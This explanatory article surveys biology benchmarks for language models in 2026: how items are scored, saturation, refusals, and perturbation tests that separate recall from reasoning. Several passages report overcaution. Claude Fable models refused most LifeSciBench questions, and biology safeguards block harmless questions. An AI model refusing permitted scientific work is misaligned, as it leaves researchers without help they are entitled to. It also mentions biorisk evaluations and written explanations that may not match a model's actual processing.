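# Testing language models on biology reasoning questions: what the scores measure and where they mislead

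## What a biology benchmark consists of and which ones are in use

A biology benchmark is a fixed set of biology questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Companies and researchers use benchmarks to compare language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Each question or task is called an item, the official answers are called the answer key, and the result is usually a single percentage. AI companies publish these percentages with most new models, and readers often take them as evidence that a model reasons like a biologist. The strength of that evidence depends a good deal on the items, which in late 2026 range from school exam questions to tasks involving raw laboratory data.

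### How a language model answers a question

Developers train a language model mainly by having it predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a passage of text. A training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the correct token slightly more likely. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns much of what textbooks, papers and web pages contain, including biology. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to high scores. After that, the parameters stay fixed. The model writes its reply one token at a time, usually choosing each with some randomness, so it can answer the same question correctly on one try and incorrectly on the next.

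Most leading models now write out their working, in text made up of reasoning tokens, before they answer. *Reasoning4Sciences* (Ferdinan, Koptyra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the use of such models in 28 scientific disciplines and took "reasoning" to mean the ability to write out step by step how to answer a question. A biologist would normally also require the model to combine facts or evidence to reach an answer it had not already stored. A model can produce several paragraphs of tidy working whether it reasons in this stricter sense or relies on recall, which means answering from a fact or a worked solution in its training data.

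Longer reasoning tends to improve accuracy, up to a point. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, grouped several models' answers to very hard exam questions by length. Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of output length until about 16,000 tokens, then fell.

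Testers can also give a model tools, most often web search and the ability to run code. The model writes a query or a short program, the result is added to its prompt as text, and the model continues. A model that works through many such steps is called an agent. Laurent (2026), announcing *LABBench2*, a set of laboratory research tasks, reported a "dramatic (though variable)" gain from tools. Web search helped most clearly with finding papers, and running code presumably explains the gain on DNA sequence problems. Two scores on the same benchmark are therefore hard to compare unless both testers state which tools the model had.

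### One item from question to score

In a simple genetics item, two healthy parents each carry one copy of a recessive disease allele, which makes a child ill only if inherited from both parents. Their daughter is healthy. What is the probability that she is a carrier? The options are (A) 1/4, (B) 1/2, (C) 2/3 and (D) 3/4, and the answer key lists C. A child of these parents is equally likely to inherit the allele from both parents, from the mother only, from the father only, or from neither. Because the daughter is healthy, the first case is impossible, and she is a carrier in two of the remaining three. People who forget to exclude the first case answer 1/2.

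The tester's program sends the model a prompt containing the question, the four options and an instruction to end with a single letter. The model writes its reasoning and then a short reply ending in C. A marking program extracts the letter and records one point because it matches the answer key. A reply ending in B would score zero, and so might a correct explanation that doesn't name a letter. The benchmark score is the mean of these points, so 170 correct answers out of 200 give 85%.

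Lucky guesses inflate multiple-choice scores somewhat. A model that knows a fraction *k* of the answers and guesses blindly among four options on the rest will score about *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A score of 85% corresponds to *k* = 80%. On a 200-question test, that means the model knows 160 answers and guesses 10 of the other 40 correctly.

An open-response version of the item has no options, and the model could reply "2/3", "67%" or "two in three". Testers can't mark these replies by comparing letters, so they often use a model judge, a second language model that decides whether a response agrees with the key. The Center for AI Safety and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, partly so that it would accept both a decimal and the equivalent fraction.

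A model's average score also depends on how the tester counts refusals. Developers train models to decline some biology questions to avoid helping anyone build a weapon, but these safeguards also block some harmless questions. Suppose a model declines 20 of 200 questions and answers 170 of the other 180 correctly. Its score is 94% if the tester excludes the refusals and 85% if the tester counts them as wrong.

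The carrier item is nearly useless as a test of reasoning, however it is marked, because it is a standard textbook problem that very probably appeared in a model's training data with its solution.

### From exam questions to research tasks

Most early comparisons relied on MMLU (Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a 2021 benchmark with questions much like that one. It has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects at school, university and professional level, including biology, anatomy, genetics and virology. By the time the Center for AI Safety and colleagues published their own test in January 2026, the best models were scoring above 90% on MMLU. The benchmark had reached saturation, meaning the best models' scores were too high to distinguish between them.

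GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), released in 2023, is a set of questions written by specialists in biology, chemistry and physics and meant to be unanswerable by web search. Nearly all reported results use GPQA Diamond, a selection of 198 of these questions. According to CodeSOTA, a site that tracks benchmark results, people with doctorates score about 65% on questions in their own field, while experts from other fields score 34%. This gap is good evidence that the questions require specialist knowledge, but weaker evidence that they require reasoning, since specialists also remember more. Because a GPQA score combines all three sciences, it can rise without any change in performance on biology.

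Unlike benchmarks built from exam questions, LAB-Bench (2024) tests tasks that a working molecular biologist does. Its roughly 2,400 items cover finding a result in the literature, reading a figure or table, looking up a database entry, spotting what went wrong in a protocol, manipulating DNA sequences and planning a cloning experiment. In *LABBench2*, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the original used multiple choice to make marking easy and gave the model the relevant figure as an image, where a scientist would have had to find it in a paper. Their successor benchmark, also called LABBench2, has more than 1,900 tasks, drops multiple choice and often leaves the model to find the material. Accuracy was 26 to 46 percentage points lower than on LAB-Bench, depending on the model and the type of task.

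Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), released in 2025, returned to closed questions but used far harder ones. Its organisers accepted a question only if leading models had failed it. The exam has 2,500 public items in more than a hundred subjects, and about 11% of them, or some 275 questions, are in biology or medicine. One of the published samples asks how many paired tendons are supported by a small bone in a hummingbird's tail. Few people could answer that, but someone who had read the right anatomical paper could do so without any reasoning. Questions that are difficult in this way seem to test the breadth of a model's knowledge more than how it handles evidence.

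The tests that developers quote most in 2026 lean towards research work. OpenAI's LifeSciBench has 750 tasks written by experts, which LabCritics' *LifeSciBench* describes as involving incomplete evidence and conflicting results. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* presents a test of judgement calls in the analysis of genomic and other biological data. BioBasicsBench came out in November and has 100 routine laboratory tasks built on raw experimental data, described in OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*. Edison Scientific, the company behind LABBench2, also lists BixBench3 in its *Benchmarks*. In that test, agents take on computational biology at the scale of a whole study. Two more tests, Terminal-Bench-Science and the Vals Science Index, cover workflows in several sciences or mix data analysis with simulation.

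OpenAI and Edison both build AI systems for the tasks their benchmarks measure, and a developer's choice of which skills to test can unintentionally favour its own models. That does not make their benchmarks bad, and few other organisations have the money to pay hundreds of experts.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, runs a separate group of tests to judge what a model could contribute to misuse. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions about practical problems in virology laboratories.

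### The best scores in late 2026

Most of the highest published scores come from developers' own release tables, especially the one in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), which includes rival companies' models. The virology figure is from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

| Benchmark | Year | Items | Format | Content | Best score on record | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
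| MMLU | 2021 | about 16,000 | multiple choice | exam questions in 57 subjects | above 90%, several models, by January 2026 | Center for AI Safety and colleagues |
| GPQA Diamond | 2023 | 198 | multiple choice | graduate biology, chemistry and physics | 96.0%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI |
| LAB-Bench | 2024 | about 2,400 | multiple choice | practical research skills | no single figure; some parts near saturation by 2026 | Laurent and colleagues |
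| Humanity's Last Exam | 2025 | 2,500 | 76% short answer, 24% multiple choice | expert questions in over 100 subjects | 65.0% with tools, Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | OpenAI |
| VCT | 2025 | 322 | choose all correct statements | practical virology | about 61%, GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | SecureBio |
| LABBench2 | 2026 | 1,912 | open response | research skills, with files and retrieval | no single figure; 26 to 46 points below LAB-Bench | Laurent and colleagues |
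| LifeSciBench | 2026 | 750 | written response | research judgement in the life sciences | 60.3%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI |

GPQA Diamond is saturated. The six models in OpenAI's table scored between 92.6% and 96.0%, all far above the 65% of human specialists. Each question is worth half a percentage point, so the highest and lowest scores differ by about seven questions. R&D World reported in June 2026 that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had measured 94.1% for its Mythos 5 model, described the benchmark as saturated and planned to stop reporting it. Google DeepMind omitted both GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam from its results table for Gemini 4 Carbon. The September records may therefore survive because companies are losing interest in publishing newer scores.

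Scores on Humanity's Last Exam have risen a lot but still leave room for improvement. The best model tested for its release scored 8.5% on the text-only questions, and GPT-5 later scored 25.3%. Claude Fable 5.1's 65.0% is not fully comparable, because that model had tools. For the slightly older Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's table lists 63.8% with tools. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports 53% from the testing company Artificial Analysis, in a run where the model refused 9% of the questions. Tools and refusals probably account for much of the eleven-point difference.

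Laurent and colleagues note that models now score higher than humans on LAB-Bench's cloning problems, with caveats about how good the human baseline was, while the database questions remain difficult even for current models. Edison Scientific's results page for LABBench2 covers nine models and was last updated in March 2026, so it has no scores for the models that came out in the autumn.

A benchmark can also fail to separate models long before it is saturated. GPT-6 Astra scored 60.3% on LifeSciBench, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.9%. Both could still gain about 40 points, but the difference between them equals three of the 750 tasks, too few to be a reason to prefer either model.

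### What people decide with the scores

Laboratories choosing a model are the most common users of benchmark scores, but headline scores probably serve them worst, mainly because of refusals. OpenAI left Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 out of its LifeSciBench and GeneBench-Pro comparisons because the models refused most of the questions. When the testing company Vals AI ran GPQA Diamond on Claude Fable 5, it passed each refused question to an older Claude model and got 93.18%. With refusals counted as failures, the score was 55.56% (110 of 198 questions), according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. Both scores are accurate, but the lower one is the better guide for a biologist who has access only to the restricted version, with no fallback model.

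Interpreting a score requires knowing the model's version as well as its name. Anthropic states in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos. R&D World reported that, in the previous release, flagged life-science queries to Fable went to a different model, Claude Opus 5. A user might therefore have received answers from a model other than the one whose score they had looked up.

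Scores can also depend on who ran the test. OpenAI reports 52.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, while Google DeepMind reports 43.3% on the same version. Their figures for GPT-6 Astra nearly agree (64.6% and 63.3%), which suggests that the gap comes from how each tester ran Fable. When the choice of model matters, it is safer to compare figures from a single tester, and safer still to try a few dozen questions from one's own work.

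For policymakers and researchers who track progress, the size of an advance depends heavily on the test. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, scores rose 0.4 points on LifeSciBench, 1.4 on GPQA Diamond and 4.8 on GeneBench-Pro (from 32.3% to 37.1%). On Terminal-Bench-Science the score nearly tripled, from 22.4%. Someone who saw only the first two figures would conclude that progress in science had stalled, but GPQA scores had little room left to rise. Terminal-Bench-Science covers long computing workflows in several sciences, and at least part of that jump may come from better use of software. The rise has continued. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that the November model scored another nine points higher, and that it ranks first on the Vals Science Index.

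The most important use of these benchmarks is in judging biological risk, where a high score counts as a warning. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra, with its biological filters switched off, scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, against 21.6% for human experts. SecureBio excluded refused questions because it wanted to measure the model's knowledge, and it says the score does not describe the help an ordinary user would get. The same model did slightly better than its predecessor on a test about human pathogens and worse on one about molecular biology, and SecureBio saw no distinct step up in capability.

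Companies use more than question-and-answer scores to judge a model's biological capability. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for that release, has separate sets of evaluations for "High" and "Critical" biological capability, the two levels at which the company's safety policy requires stronger precautions. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, highlights some of the card's exploratory tests that look more like research. In one, the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 results that academics had obtained but not yet made public.

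Anthropic also runs trials in which teams of experts work on a hard biological problem with the model's help. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results for Claude Mythos 5.2. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in the allotted 16 hours without the model, but no team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its second threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz agreed, but complained that the company had not made clear what kind of higher number would have changed its decision.

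## Telling recall from reasoning

Recall and reasoning can produce the same correct answer, and a benchmark score depends only on the answer. They differ in how much of the answer the solver already had. A solver that recalls supplies the answer from memory, while one that reasons works it out by combining general rules and background facts with the information in the question, such as a family tree or the description of an experiment.

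The same question can therefore test recall in one solver and reasoning in another. A student who has seen the carrier problem before remembers the answer, 2/3, while a student who knows only how alleles pass from parent to child has to work it out. Testers can rarely tell which of these a language model did, because few developers publish their training data.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A biology benchmark can give stable scores and still have low construct validity as a test of reasoning if models can answer most of its questions from recall.

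### Why biology blurs the line

A physics problem can often include the two or three laws needed to solve it, but biological rules have exceptions, and a solver who doesn't know them can reason correctly to a wrong answer. For example, the DNA letters TGA mark the end of a protein in the standard genetic code but encode the amino acid tryptophan in human mitochondria. Someone who applies the standard code to a mitochondrial gene makes no logical error but predicts a protein that is too short. Reasoning well in biology requires knowing many facts, and a test that removed this requirement would probably measure general logic on questions worded in biological terms.

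An item's difficulty is a poor guide to whether it tests recall or reasoning. Unlike the hummingbird question, some first-year genetics problems need several steps of inference but only facts that a beginner knows.

Item writers can better separate recall from reasoning by listing the facts an item requires, then either printing them in the item or testing them separately. If a model knows that TGA encodes tryptophan in mitochondria but still predicts a protein that ends at that codon, the error is in its reasoning. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* describes a related method for MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. Testers run the original questions, keep those the model answers correctly, and alter them. A later failure is then less likely to come from missing knowledge. A model's answers vary between tries,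 though, so it would have missed some of the kept questions on a second try even without any alteration. It therefore seems sensible to run the originals twice.

### A gene-regulation problem in two versions

A perturbation test changes a question so that a remembered answer is wrong but the reasoning needed is much the same. The lac operon, a set of genes in the bacterium *E. coli*, is a good topic for an example because nearly every genetics course covers it.

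The bacterium makes an enzyme that digests lactose, but only when lactose is present. A protein called the repressor binds to a short stretch of DNA beside the enzyme's gene and blocks transcription, the copying of the gene into RNA. When lactose enters the cell, a molecule made from it attaches to the repressor. The repressor then comes off the DNA, and the cell starts making the enzyme. (Glucose also affects this system, but the problem leaves it out.) A typical exam question is what happens in a mutant that has lost the repressor. That mutant makes the enzyme all the time because nothing blocks the gene.

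For the altered version, the item writer replaces the familiar names with protein Q, site K, enzyme E and sugar S, and reverses one relationship. Protein Q is now an activator, so the cell can transcribe the gene for E only while Q is bound to site K. Sugar S still makes Q come off the DNA. The item states all of this, so the solver needs no outside knowledge of the system.

The table gives the answers for a normal cell and four mutants. The added copies are on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA separate from the chromosome.

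| Cell | Familiar version (repressor): when is the enzyme made? | Altered version (activator): when is the enzyme made? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | only with the sugar | only without the sugar |
| Regulatory protein missing | always | never |
| Regulatory protein missing, working copy of its gene added | only with the sugar | only without the sugar |
| Binding site missing | always | never |
| Binding site missing, another copy of the site added | always | never |

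A second copy of the gene on the plasmid can make up for a missing protein, because the protein it produces drifts through the cell to the binding site on the chromosome and restores normal control. A second binding site on the plasmid can't make up for a broken one on the chromosome, because a site affects only the gene beside it on the same piece of DNA.

The tester has to ask when the cell makes the enzyme. A model that answers the altered items from memory of the lac operon will then get every row wrong. If the question were only "Does the second copy restore normal control?", the same model would pass, because the answer is yes for the protein and no for the site in both versions.

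The question must also describe the plasmid carefully. Suppose the plasmid carries both a working site and a working copy of the enzyme's gene, and the chromosome lacks the site. In the repressor version, the chromosomal gene can't be repressed, so the cell makes the enzyme all the time. In the activator version, the chromosomal gene stays silent but the plasmid's gene works normally, so the cell as a whole appears rescued. The textbook rule that a second copy can't rescue a lost operator therefore gives the wrong answer for the whole cell. That makes this a better perturbation item, provided the question specifies whether it concerns the whole cell or the chromosomal gene.

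Even this version doesn't completely rule out recall. *E. coli* also has well-known activators, such as the one that controls its arabinose genes, and a model could recall part of the answer from those.

### What a drop from 90% to 65% would mean

Suppose a tester writes 100 such pairs, and a model correctly answers 90 of the familiar items and 65 of the altered ones. The simplest interpretation is that the model solved 65 of the familiar items by a method that still works after the change and recalled the answers to the other 25, which would be 28% of its 90 correct answers.

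The two totals don't determine how many correct answers the model lost, because it may have solved some altered items whose familiar versions it got wrong. If it did so for all ten, it solved only 55 pairs in both versions and lost 35 of its original correct answers, or 39%. Testers should therefore count the outcomes pair by pair instead of subtracting one percentage from the other.

Guessing can also hide some of the recall. The answers in the table are "always", "never", "only with the sugar" and "only without the sugar". If a model's remembered answer doesn't fit and it guesses among the four, it will be right a quarter of the time. A loss of 25 points would then come from about 33 items, since three quarters of 33 is roughly 25.

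The altered items may simply be harder, so none of these calculations shows that recall caused the drop. The test therefore needs a human control. If biology students score 88% on the familiar items and 66% on the altered ones, their drop is only three points smaller than the model's, and the model's drop is weak evidence of anything peculiar to it. If they instead score 85% on the altered items, they lose 3 points while the model loses 25, and recall becomes a much better explanation.

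Students who have studied the lac operon may also be remembering answers. A fairer comparison would use people who have learned what repressors and activators do but have never worked through this operon.

A tester without volunteers can still learn something by making the two changes separately. One extra version uses invented names but keeps the repressor, and another keeps the lac names but turns the repressor into an activator. The reversed problem has the same logic under either set of names, so if the model does worse on it with the lac names, the familiar names are probably leading it to the old answer.

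### Replacing the correct option

Writing good altered questions takes an expert a long time. A much quicker method is to replace the correct option in a multiple-choice question with "none of the other answers". This becomes the correct answer, so a model can't succeed by recognising the old option. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) introduced the method in *None of the Others* and tried it on 13,346 questions from MMLU and 950 from a private set of Spanish university-entrance exams. Scores on the English MMLU questions fell from 89% to 65% for OpenAI's o3-mini, from 86% to 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 66% to 9% for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

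Averaged across models, accuracy fell by 57% on MMLU and 50% on the private exams. These are relative losses, so a fall from 80% to 40% counts as 50%. The slightly larger loss on MMLU, whose questions are public, fits with some memorisation. But the models also lost half their accuracy on the private questions, which they can hardly have memorised because nobody had published them. Most of the effect must have another cause, such as a habit of matching questions to familiar concepts or difficulty with the new option.

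The best-known use of the method is in medicine. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) made the same substitution in 100 MedQA questions and had a clinician check each result. They kept the 68 questions for which "none of the other answers" was now correct. The other 32 presumably still had a defensible option, as could easily happen when a question is about the "most appropriate" treatment.

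All six models did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 went from 63 correct answers to 57, o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Llama 3.3 70B from 55 to 29. The other three (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) each got 18 to 25 fewer right, although the paper's text and table don't match on which model had which drop. The two models trained to reason before answering, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had the smallest drops.

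To answer the altered question, the solver must be confident enough to reject all three remaining treatments or diagnoses, whereas the original only requires picking the best of four options, even if the solver isn't sure it is ideal. Bedi and colleagues are therefore not quite right to argue that the clinical reasoning is unchanged and that a model which truly reasoned would keep its score. Doctors might lose points on the altered questions too, but the study had no human control.

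Models also seem to avoid the answer "none of the above" for reasons unrelated to medicine. In *None of the Others*, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 9%, far below the 25% expected from blind guessing. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models have learned from real exams that this option is usually wrong. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Cystoscopic Image Interpretation and Bladder Lesion Classification* reports the same reluctance in a task where nobody had removed a familiar answer. When classifying bladder images, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o recognised only 9.5% to 27.3% of those that belonged under "none of the above", depending on the prompt. OpenAI's o3 recognised 45.5% without examples in the prompt and 63.6% with them.

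### Newer models and the same substitution

The models in these two studies of "none of the others" are old by late 2026. *ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the substitution with models from 2025, on medical exams and on the college biology and medical genetics questions in MMLU, and still found a drop.

| Model | Questions | Original | With "none" as the answer | Points lost | Reported by |
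|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MedQA, 68 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 | Bedi and colleagues |
| o3-mini | MedQA, 68 | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 | Bedi and colleagues |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MedQA, 68 | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 | Bedi and colleagues |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MedQA, 1,259 | 83.1% | 41.7% | 41.4 | Cocchieri and colleagues |
| GPT-5-mini | MedQA, 1,259 | 94.4% | 72.4% | 22.0 | Cocchieri and colleagues |
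| GPT-5-mini | college biology, 109 | 98.1% | 74.3% | 23.8 | Cocchieri and colleagues |
| GPT-5-mini | medical genetics, 82 | 98.8% | 87.8% | 11.0 | Cocchieri and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | college biology, 109 | 98.2% | 68.8% | 29.4 | Cocchieri and colleagues |

Llama 3.3 70B lost about 40 points in both studies, which suggests that the small 2025 study's result was not a fluke. The stronger models' scores on ReMedQA are harder to interpret. ReMedQA kept 1,259 of MedQA's 1,273 test questions after removing those that made no sense without their options, whereas a clinician rejected about a third of the altered questions in the earlier study. If a similar share of ReMedQA's altered questions still have a defensible option, even a perfect solver would lose many points, and GPT-5-mini's 72.4% might be close to the ceiling.

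ReMedQA also contains the best evidence that the drop is not mainly a failure to find the answer. When Cocchieri and colleagues removed the options, GPT-5-mini wrote a correct answer to 93.5% of the biology questions. When they gave it the three wrong options and "none of the provided options", it was right on only 74.3%. So on roughly a fifth of the questions, the model could produce the answer unaided but chose a wrong option when the right one was absent. We can't tell from the substitution whether the model recalled those unaided answers or reasoned its way to them.

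Other results in the same study suggest that the format contributes to the drop. GPT-5-mini scored 12 points lower on the college biology questions when the options were relabelled with Roman numerals, without changing the biology, though Gemini 2.5 Flash lost none. When given only the options, GPT-5-mini chose "none" on 3.5% of the MedQA questions, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The drop seems to come from a bias against choosing "none", disputed answers and some real dependence on familiar options, but nobody has worked out how much each contributes.

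ReMedQA tested closed models at a low reasoning-effort setting to save money, which the researchers acknowledge may underestimate the models. No published test of the substitution seems to cover the strongest models of late 2026, so it is unknown whether they still show the drop. Unaltered MedQA questions no longer help, because the benchmark is saturated. Vals AI has since archived its *MedQA* page, where the top score in April 2026, 96.52%, still belonged to OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024.

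The closest evidence on current models comes from *From Small to Large* (2026), a November study of twelve models on four medical benchmarks. It compares large models with smaller ones from the same providers that users could run on their own computers. The large models led by 10.1 points on ordinary multiple choice and by 13.4 points when the researchers withheld the options. The gap widened for all six providers. Smaller models evidently still benefit more from seeing the options, though this could be because they recognize the answer or because they eliminate bad options.

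### Changing the evidence

A better perturbation makes a different substantive answer correct, as the activator version of the lac problem does, and so avoids the awkward "none" option. In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built 5,383 pairs of patient descriptions this way. The first description in each pair presents a typical case of a disease. The second keeps most of the text but replaces the few symptoms that distinguish that disease from a close rival, so the rival becomes the correct diagnosis.

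Their main measure is how often a model that diagnoses the original case correctly gives the same diagnosis for the altered case. If a model diagnoses 800 of 1,000 original cases correctly and repeats its diagnosis for the altered versions of 200 of those, the rate is 200/800, or 25%. Other wrong diagnoses for the altered case don't count towards the rate.

The same idea would improve the gene-regulation test. Suppose the model gets 25 altered items wrong. Each item has three wrong options, so if the errors were random, about eight would match the remembered answer. If 20 match it, confusion alone is a poor explanation.

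Chen and colleagues tested 17 models and agents. The leading models were highly accurate on the ordinary cases but repeated the old diagnosis on the altered ones at rates the researchers call severe. In more than 35% of its errors, GPT-5 completely overlooked the changed symptoms. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and accepted 96.1%, so faulty items probably explain few of the errors. However, accepting a diagnosis is easier than reaching it, and the altered cases were designed to keep many features of the original disease. The study would be more convincing if it included a score for physicians who had to diagnose both versions.

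Without paired questions, the causes of a score gap are much harder to separate. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on a collection of medical tests that included MedQA and M-ARC, a set of questions written to mislead solvers who rely on familiar patterns. The average score was 78.4% on MedQA and 36.8% on M-ARC. The gap may well reflect a reliance on familiar patterns, but the two sets contain different questions, and M-ARC's could simply be harder. The averages also include many small models, so they are weak evidence of how the best ones perform.

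Researchers can also change the evidence in the prompt while keeping the question and its answer fixed. If a model answers from memory, this should not affect its accuracy. In *CellChain*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two cell lines is more sensitive to a given compound, and supplied each line's record of responses to other compounds. In a second run, they swapped the two records. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, accuracy was on average 13.0 percentage points higher with the correct records than with the swapped ones.

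The models were clearly using the evidence, but they may not have been reasoning in any demanding sense, since a crude rule such as "choose the line that was more sensitive before" would also do better with the correct records. Xia and colleagues do not infer from accuracy how the models reasoned. They also found that small differences in overall accuracy could hide many changed answers, because corrections and new errors cancelled out.

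### Marking the explanation

Another approach is to grade the model's account of how it reached the answer, because a score based only on final answers would miss faulty reasoning. Ferdinan and colleagues cite a medical model that was 95% accurate in diagnosis even though 68% of its logic was clinically incorrect.

The most detailed attempt to tell recall from reasoning in cell biology is PertReasonQA, from *PertReason* (Kim, Gao and colleagues, 2026). Each item names a cell type, a perturbation such as a drug or a silenced gene, and a separate gene whose activity the researchers measured. The model predicts whether that gene's activity goes up, goes down or stays the same. It also lists a proposed chain of interactions connecting the perturbation to the measured gene.

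The reference chains come from databases of known interactions, in which +1 stands for activation and −1 for inhibition. Silencing a gene also counts as −1. If an experimenter silences gene A, which normally activates B, and B normally inhibits C, the product of the signs is (−1) × (+1) × (−1) = +1, so C should become more active. For genes whose activity changed, the researchers kept only chains whose product matched the measured direction of change. A model's explanation counts as correct if its interactions form an unbroken chain and include at least half of those in the reference.

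The results depend heavily on whether the prompt contains candidate chains. Without them, PertReasonLM, the model the researchers trained, achieved a balanced accuracy of 69.5%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on the three outcomes, so guessing gives about 33%. In 42.4% of cases, the model gave the right answer with an explanation that failed the test. When the prompt contained candidate chains, this happened in 0.8% of cases.

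The candidate chains may not have made the model reason soundly. Qwen3-4B, a small general model, also gave far better explanations when it could copy from them, but its balanced accuracy was only 36.4%, and in 52.6% of cases its explanation passed while its answer was wrong. Explanation scores can reward copying, just as answer scores can reward recall, so the explanation and the answer both need to be right on the same item.

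The predictions are also hard for larger models. On a subset of 1,991 examples, GPT-5.6 Sol reached a balanced accuracy of 43.7%, well below that of PertReasonLM, a much smaller model trained on this kind of task.

The reference chains are also less certain than an ordinary answer key. A biology expert compared 160 of them with the literature and judged 58.1% supported, 38.8% uncertain and 3.1% unsupported. Cells often have several routes from one gene to another, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a valid alternative may receive a low mark. An explanation that fails the test may therefore be wrong, or it may be correct but differ from the reference. Experts could help distinguish these cases by reading a sample of the failures.

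*Plausibility Is Not Prediction* (2026) argues that a model can write a persuasive explanation whenever it finds some link between a drug and a gene, even if the measured response is negative. Published pathways connect so many genes that a plausible explanation is usually available. Graders who mark explanations on plausibility alone will tend to reward knowledge of those pathways and good writing.

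### Right answers with wrong explanations

The main objection to marking explanations is that a written explanation may not describe the processing that produced the answer. An experienced microscopist can identify a cell type correctly but give a poor reason for it. A language model might likewise reach an answer by sound internal steps and then write an incomplete or mistaken explanation.

Some evidence suggests that a model's answer doesn't depend on every written step. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) tested nine models by interfering with their written reasoning in seven different ways. After each interference, the model continued from that point eight times, and it counted as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight final answers were correct. The models were generally robust to all seven kinds of interference, and larger models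 were more so. They may have detected and repaired the damage, which would be a sign of good reasoning, but a model that had memorized the answer would also recover.

*The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) tests the more charitable explanation. The researchers trained models to write down intermediate results at different intervals, then altered steps in the problems. Models trained with long intervals kept giving the right final answer more often than their written derivations could justify. The researchers checked whether the models had silently ignored or corrected the altered steps, but neither explained the pattern. They concluded that these models fell back on pattern recognition. Because the models were specially trained, the finding doesn't show that a right answer with a wrong explanation always comes from recall.

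The objection seems correct that a bad explanation doesn't always prove bad reasoning, but it applies equally to good explanations. If a model's explanation is an unreliable record of its processing, a tidy derivation is weak evidence that the model reasoned. Perturbation tests are more useful for telling recall from reasoning because they depend on how the model's answers change and don't rely on its explanations.

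For some uses, the explanation matters whether the model recalled its answer or reasoned its way to it. A laboratory may use the mechanism a model names to choose which gene to silence next. If that mechanism is wrong, the laboratory can waste months on the wrong gene, even if the model's original prediction was correct.

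## Questions that require reading experimental data

A model can't recall the result of an unpublished experiment, so testers can reduce the role of memory by giving it measurements, images or raw data files and asking what follows from them. The model still needs background knowledge, but a memorized answer helps little if the right answer depends on the particular data.

Writing the answer key then becomes the hard part. The key to an exam question can come from a textbook, but a tester who uses experimental data has to know what the data really show. Benchmarks released in 2026 deal with this in several ways.

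| Benchmark | Tasks | What the model receives | Where the official answer comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| BABE | three questions per paper or chapter | findings from the literature | the source, as experts read it |
| CellChain | 590 | several kinds of evidence about cells | withheld measurements and treatment records |
| BioBasicsBench | 100 | images and readings from routine experiments | a reference answer for each experiment |
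| GeneBench-Pro | 129 | simulated data files | the correct analysis of data with known faults |
| BioMysteryBench | 99 | real sequencing and other data | records of what the samples were |
| BixBench3 | 20 | the raw data behind a paper | the paper's own output files |
| LabBench | 20 | a laboratory's records up to a decision | what the laboratory decided |

### Conclusions from published papers

The simplest design is to write questions about published work. For *BABE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote three questions about each of a set of recent papers and book chapters from 12 areas of biology. One skill the questions are meant to test is reading a Western blot, an image in which a darker band means that a sample contains more of a protein. Before concluding that a drug raised the protein's level, the solver has to compare the band with a loading control (a protein that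 should be equally abundant in every sample) and consider which cells the researchers used. A panel of senior experts checked the answers and removed questions that were too easy.

GPT-5.1 had the highest average score, 52.3, just ahead of Gemini 3 Pro with 52.0; both models date from late 2025. When GPT-5.1 tried each question eight times and only its best try counted, its score rose to 76.0, so it could often reach a better answer than the one it usually gave. The weakest models spent much of their reasoning revisiting earlier steps without making progress.

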